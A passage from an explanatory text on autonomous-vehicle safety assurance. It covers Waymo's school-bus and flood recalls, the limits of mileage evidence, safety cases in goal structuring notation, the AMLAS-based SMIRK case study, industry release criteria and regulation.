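Three causes had thus led to the same hazardous behaviour, and removing one left the other two. Waymo was still learning about the triggering conditions after its correction. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the company met with the Austin school district in December 2025 to review data collection on different light patterns and conditions. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate. According to Reuters, the regulator said most of the incidents had occurred after the remedy was complete, while Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

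Waymo also maintains that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do, which may be true. State transport directors, cited in Education Week (2026), estimate from surveys that drivers break school-bus laws 42 million times a year, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers. But a comparison requires knowing how often both Waymo's cars and human drivers encounter school buses. Waymo reports thousands of encounters a week in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, and NHTSA has asked for the exact number. Even a favourable comparison would only support a positive risk balance and would not settle whether the risk to children getting off a bus is acceptable under Clause 7.

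### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

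The triggering condition was deep water on a faster road. The car detected the water well enough to respond, so the insufficiency lay in the response, which allowed it to slow without stopping. The system would have done well on a test that measured only how reliably its sensors detect water. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) dates the affected software back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present for up to four years before a car encountered the conditions that exposed it.

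Waymo does not say in the report whether it had simulated a flooded road. A simulator would need a model of moving water to reproduce the loss of control, but a much simpler simulator could show that the car does not stop when it detects a flood. The report's chronology starts on 20 April and omits the earlier incident, so it is unclear whether Waymo had already analysed that incident and, if so, what it concluded.

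On the day of the second incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to its maps. This was an interim remedy for all 3,791 vehicles while the company developed a permanent one. The restrictions make the cars less likely to encounter floodwater but don't change how they respond to it. If no Waymo enters a flood in the following year, that will mainly show how well the restrictions work and will provide little evidence of what a car would do if it reached a flooded road.

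### Events that nobody records

The first school-bus event that Waymo attributed to the August software did not lead to a citation. Citations depend on a camera or a police officer, and Austin's buses have cameras. Suppose a fleet encounters 60,000 stopped school buses without receiving a citation. If every violation led to a citation, the zero-failure rule would give an upper limit of one violation per 20,000 encounters. If only one in ten did, the limit would be one per 2,000.

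Crash comparisons have the opposite problem. Operators of driverless cars must report crashes to NHTSA, but human drivers often do not call the police, and NHTSA has estimated that about 32 per cent of injury crashes in the United States go unreported. If a driverless fleet has 20 injury crashes where police records suggest 100 for human drivers, the apparent reduction is 80 per cent. Correcting the human figure to 147 for unreported crashes raises the reduction to 86 per cent. Analysts therefore have to define the outcome the same way for both groups. Airbag deployments are a useful outcome because they depend less on anyone's decision to report.

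A report can also omit a critical fact. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA on the October 2023 collision left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and the company later paid penalties for the omission. A database entry based on those reports would have recorded that the car braked for a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

### New software and new roads

Waymo's fleet had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles could not reveal a behaviour that first appeared with the August software. A total that spans many releases describes the average of past versions. If a company issued new software every four weeks and drove 3.2 million kilometres a week, each version would collect about 13 million kilometres. If a version had no failures over that distance, the zero-failure rule would put the upper limit on its failure rate at one per 4.3 million kilometres,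 however far earlier versions had driven.

Kilometres driven before the update still count as evidence about a hazard the update did not affect, but the school-bus case illustrates how difficult it can be to show that a hazard was unaffected. Waymo changed its prediction of other road users, and the effect appeared in a rule about not obstructing buses.

A change of operating area weakens old evidence in a similar way. Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. In June 2026 it recalled its software because cars could enter and drive in freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 vehicles twice in November 2026, once over closed freeway lanes and once because they did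 not stay stopped for police hand signals.

Fleet averages can hide such a change. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million kilometres in the city and three per million on newly opened freeways. If freeways make up 5 per cent of its driving, the average rises from 1 to only 1.1, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. If they make up half, the average rises to 2. The manufacturer therefore has to report freeway kilometres separately from the first day, starting with no evidence for them.

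## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A manufacturer has to explain in a safety case why its road kilometres, simulated failure rates and detector tests together justify releasing the car, because these results alone do not provide a judgement about residual risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

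Engineers often draw safety cases in goal structuring notation (GSN). A rectangle contains a claim (a "goal" in GSN), such as "The car brakes in time for pedestrians in low sun". A parallelogram contains a strategy, which explains how smaller claims together support a larger one, for example by covering each range of sun elevation. Circles at the bottom contain the evidence, such as a report on track tests. Other symbols show the context in which a claim applies (such as the roads and speeds), the assumptions behind it, and the justification for a strategy.

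The arrows in a safety case diagram connect each claim to its support but do not show how strong that support is. A circle labelled "simulation report" looks the same whether the report covers 50 runs or 50 million.

### A short case for emergency braking

The top claim (G1) of a safety case for the emergency-braking car could be that the risk from missed pedestrians is acceptable within the operational design domain. The claim's context would include an acceptance criterion, such as one missed pedestrian per million encounters. A full case would need a parallel argument about unnecessary braking.

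| Claim | Tests that support it | Assumption that would defeat it if false |
|---|---|---|
| G2: The car handles the known hazardous scenarios well enough | Falsification and adversarial tests to find them, then track tests of the repaired car | The repair works beyond the exact conditions of the original failure |
| G3: In encounters that the simulator can represent, the failure rate is at most 0.5 per million | Random or importance-sampled simulation | The exposure distribution is right and the sampler misses no failure mode |
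| G4: Undiscovered hazards that the simulator cannot represent add at most 0.5 per million | Recorded traffic, road driving, staged encounters on a track | The recordings preserve the details that matter and come from the right roads |
| G5: The simulator is accurate enough for G3 | Sensor measurements, track repeats of simulated runs | Agreement in the tested conditions extends to the untested ones |
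| G6: Monitoring after release would reveal a wrong estimate in time | On-board recorders, incident reports, a plan for restricting the car's use | Somebody notices the failures that the car itself does not detect |

Falsification supports G2 directly and helps with G3 by showing which failure modes the sampler has to include. The estimate for G3 has to come from random sampling, and it covers undiscovered hazards as long as the simulator can represent them.

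Suppose the team draws 7.8 million encounters at random from the exposure distribution and simulates them without a failure. This supports G3 with 98 per cent confidence. For G4, suppose recordings show with 99 per cent confidence that at most 0.05 per cent of real encounters contain something the simulator cannot represent. The car can then fail in up to one in 1,000 of these encounters and still meet the criterion. Showing with 98 per cent confidence that it fails no more often than this takes about 3,900 such encounters without a failure. The three error probabilities (2, 1 and 2 per cent) add up to 5 per cent, so the two limits together support the criterion with 95 per cent confidence, provided that G5 is true. If the team is only 90 per cent sure of G5, the figure drops to 85 per cent.

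If difficult encounters make up 0.05 per cent of all encounters, a fleet in ordinary traffic would need 7.8 million encounters to meet those 3,900. A road test without any simulation would need only 3 million to support the same criterion. Simulation therefore saves driving in this example only if the difficult encounters can come from somewhere else, such as a test track or cars already in service. Its clearer advantage is that the team can repeat it after a software change. At ten seconds per run, a thousand computers could rerun the 7.8 million simulated encounters in less than a day.

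### The AMLAS method and the SMIRK system

Manufacturers rarely publish a complete safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides one for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system built in the simulator Pro-SiVIC. SMIRK is a research demonstrator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), provides reusable argument patterns and a process for producing the evidence to fill them. The process has six stages and produces 34 documents and other items of evidence.

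| Stage | What the team has to argue | Main evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The safety requirements given to the learned component fit the system's hazards | A hazard analysis workshop |
| Requirements | The component's detailed requirements express those safety requirements | A formal inspection of the specification |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Generation scripts, inspections and automatic checks |
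| Learning | The type of model and its training are suitable | A development log and internal tests |
| Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in training | Tests led by a different company |
| Deployment | The complete system still meets the requirements | 76 simulated scenarios and a log of errors |

The SMIRK case assumes that the earlier hazard analysis produced the right safety requirements. AMLAS leaves that analysis to the wider safety process, and the SMIRK team used ISO 21448 for it.

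SMIRK's operational design domain is an empty country road with clear markings, in fine weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h, and there is at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. When the radar predicts a collision with an object within four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small version of an off-the-shelf object detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian and two further checks do not reject the detection, the car brakes at full power.

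Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something other than a pedestrian. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but easier to control because the driver can still brake. The performance requirements cover detection, false detections, the pedestrian's position and the software's speed. They adapted most of these requirements from earlier work and took the minimum detection rate of 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance.

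### SMIRK's data and its guard against unfamiliar objects

The simulator's catalogue had eight human figures. The team ran each figure through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and added 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. The mix of men, women and children roughly followed the statistics on pedestrian deaths in Sweden, but with a higher share of women to reduce possible bias.

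No human figure appeared in more than one dataset. The developers trained the detector on two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, and the independent testers used a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Using different figures made the test stricter than a random split of the images, which would have put nearly identical pictures of the same figure in both the training and test sets.

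The detector mistook too many cones and pyramids for pedestrians, so SMIRK has an out-of-distribution guard, which rejects objects unlike those in the training data. The guard is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image to a small set of numbers and tries to rebuild it. It was trained on the same images as the detector, so it should rebuild familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects an object if the average squared error between the original and rebuilt images exceeds 0.004, and then ignores it for the rest of the scenario. The guard worked poorly at close range, and the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

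### What SMIRK's tests found

The independent test used 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

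Borg and colleagues conclude that the detector with the guard meets every requirement. However, their written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, and they tested against a limit of 3 per cent. Under the written requirements, the version with the guard fails on sequences, and the version without it fails on false detections. The misses also cluster within sequences, as in the earlier discussion of missed frames. If misses were independent and occurred at the same overall rate, only about 0.4 per cent of sequences would have had two or more.

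The guard removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but rejected 2,762 correct ones, all within 50 metres. In the published results by type of pedestrian, 92 per cent of these rejected detections were of the construction worker. The detector alone had found him slightly more reliably than the businesswoman. With the guard, SMIRK missed him in 3.8 per cent of images and her in 0.13 per cent. The reason may be his work clothes, since the network was trained on ordinary and business clothes. Under Clause 7 of ISO 21448, a manufacturer would have to consider whether this creates an unreasonable risk for road workers, even if the average is acceptable.

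The team then tested the complete system. They chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. They also chose 13 scenarios with geometric shapes, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10 per cent. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two scenarios, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit them at almost its initial speed of 58 km/h. The test still counted as a pass because the requirement was to start braking.

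The case supports the claim that the component meets its requirements in the simulator, apart from the discrepancy over sequences. It cannot support a claim about residual risk on the road, because it contains no exposure distribution. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs had been a random sample of real encounters, they would only have put an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the rate of failures to brake.

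Borg and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Developers had to add every object in the simulated scenes, so the detector was exposed to few objects other than pedestrians. All the human figures had the same radar signature, and the shapes had a simpler one. SMIRK also operates without the other assistance systems found in a modern car. The safety case was long even though it covered only a single pedestrian on an empty road.

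### When evidence shares a weakness

The claims in the emergency-braking case cover different parts of the risk, so their error probabilities add. When two bodies of evidence support the same claim, their error probabilities multiply, but only if the evidence is independent. Two tests are independent in this sense if, when a car has a dangerous weakness, one test missing it does not make the other more likely to miss it.

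Take the earlier example of a team that gives a weakness even odds and a simulated search that has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. If there is also a probability c that the simulator cannot reproduce the weakness at all, the chance that n searches all miss it is

c + (1 − c) · 0.1ⁿ

The table shows how likely the weakness still is after every search has come back clean.

| Clean searches | c = 0 | c = 5% |
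|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 10 | below one in a billion | 4.8% |

If there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator has a blind spot, nearly all the benefit of simulated searches comes from the first two. After three searches that find nothing, the probability that a weakness remains is 4.8 per cent, and a fourth clean search would leave it at 4.8 per cent. A track test that misses half of all such weaknesses is a much poorer test than a simulated search, but if its misses are independent of the simulator's, a clean result after the three searches would cut the probability to 2.5 per cent.

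A shared dataset has the same effect. If a team takes both its exposure distribution and its catalogue of scenario types from the same recordings, comparing them will not reveal what is missing from both. SMIRK's verification used independent testers and new human figures, but the images came from the same simulator as the training data. Adding more figures from the simulator's catalogue would not test how the detector responds to images from a real camera.

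Each additional failure-free result adds less evidence than the last, even when the tests share no weakness. After 30 million failure-free kilometres, halving the upper limit on the failure rate under the zero-failure rule takes another 30 million without a failure, and halving it again takes 60 million more.

### How Waymo decides on a release

Companies do not agree on how to weigh such evidence. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* had no established way to tell when they had enough scenarios. Waymo (2025) wrote that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case that a vehicle is ready for deployment.

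*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes Waymo's safety case and its approach to determining that no unreasonable risk remains. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) presents twelve criteria that the company uses to review each release. Four of them draw heavily on the kinds of evidence discussed here.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
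|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | How the software responds to conflicts that others cause, compared with a reference model such as an attentive, unimpaired driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, from real and simulated events, compared with human drivers |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, collected from all the criteria |
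| High severity | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones still appear |

The last criterion uses the discovery rate of new scenarios as part of a qualitative judgement, not as an estimate of the missing mass. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet add up all the sources of risk in a single number. Waymo instead checks whether methods that each cover only part of the risk give consistent results. It then compares its predictions with the service record after release.

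Waymo's safety case is an argument that the company's methods and decision procedures, applied consistently, will lead to acceptably safe releases. It does not itself approve a release; for that, reviewers apply the twelve criteria to the software in question. The paper gives no numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators should first agree on the measures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the criteria how close a release came to rejection.

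Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes over several months. Two months later, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. The audit evaluated the programmes against industry standards and best practices, which is different from measuring how often assistants give wrong answers.

### The review of Aurora's safety case

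Aurora, which operates driverless lorries in the United States, published a general framework for its safety case in 2021. In the first quarter of 2026 it hired the safety engineering company Edge Case to review the case itself. After three months, Edge Case announced that the case was well structured, in line with industry best practice and actively maintained.

Edge Case examined the structure of the whole case but only a sample of its claims, which it selected itself. A sample can easily miss isolated weaknesses. If 2 per cent of the claims in a large safety case were poorly supported, a random sample of 50 would have a 36 per cent chance of including none of them. Edge Case's announcement gives neither the sample size nor any weaknesses found. It lists ISO 26262, the American standard UL 4600 and guidance from the US road safety regulator among the review criteria, but not ISO 21448.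 The review therefore does not publicly confirm that Aurora's estimate of residual risk meets Clause 11.

Aurora paid for the review, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. According to the announcement, he does not select projects or review or influence reports. This reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because Edge Case's managers still answer to a board that includes their client's chief executive. Others could judge the work if they had the full report, including the sampled claims and the objections raised.

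Borg and colleagues found that industrial partners in the SMIRK project were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply legal liability. The team could publish the safety case only after largely removing the record of which partner had contributed what.

### What approval rules ask for

Some of the documents that a manufacturer may have to consider are binding and others are voluntary.

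| Document | Status | Relevance to the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where countries apply it | Assessors of automated lane-keeping systems must be competent in ISO 21448 |
| German ordinance on autonomous vehicles | Binding in Germany | Compliance with ISO 21448 suffices for a state-of-the-art safety assessment |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Binding in the EU | Acceptance criteria must fit the operational design domain, and simulation tools must be credible |
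| UN Regulation No. 185 | Awaiting adoption, with objections possible until late January 2027 | Virtual test tools for automated driving must be credible |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, without a pass mark for performance |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Voluntary specification | Guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems |

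Putze and colleagues give the example of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which received approval for German roads in 2022 and, according to the manufacturer, meets Regulation 157.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that Regulation 157 and the EU regulation both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. Neither reduces safety to a fixed number of test kilometres. The EU regulation ties the acceptance criteria to the system's operational design domain, but Regulation 157 does not. This matters because a car that drives only on motorways should be compared with human drivers on motorways. The review also finds it unclear how manufacturers should deal with aspects of safety that accident statistics do not capture.

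Civil aviation guidance is more specific. Putze and colleagues note that it sets a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

### Should simulation replace road testing?

Companies that rely on simulation argue that road testing is a poor way to find rare dangers. According to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*, Aurora simulates millions of scenarios, including some that are impractical or unsafe to stage on real roads. Its lorries drive thousands of miles a month, but the company says it cannot test everything that way. Efficiency is another argument for simulation, since Feng and colleagues accelerated testing by using trained traffic.

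Frequent software changes strengthen the argument, because even a fleet as large as Waymo's in 2025 would need more than nine weeks to drive the 30 million kilometres for one test.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that engineers will still need some road data, which is a reason not to replace road testing entirely with simulation. Borg and colleagues recommend comparing simulated tests with physical ones, since the two can give different results. Neither group objects to using simulation, and Aurora itself combines it with road tests.

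The disagreement is mainly about how much road driving a simulated result can replace. It can replace more for one car following another, where engineers can measure everything the model needs, than for a camera facing a low sun. It cannot replace any road driving for a hazard that the simulator cannot represent.
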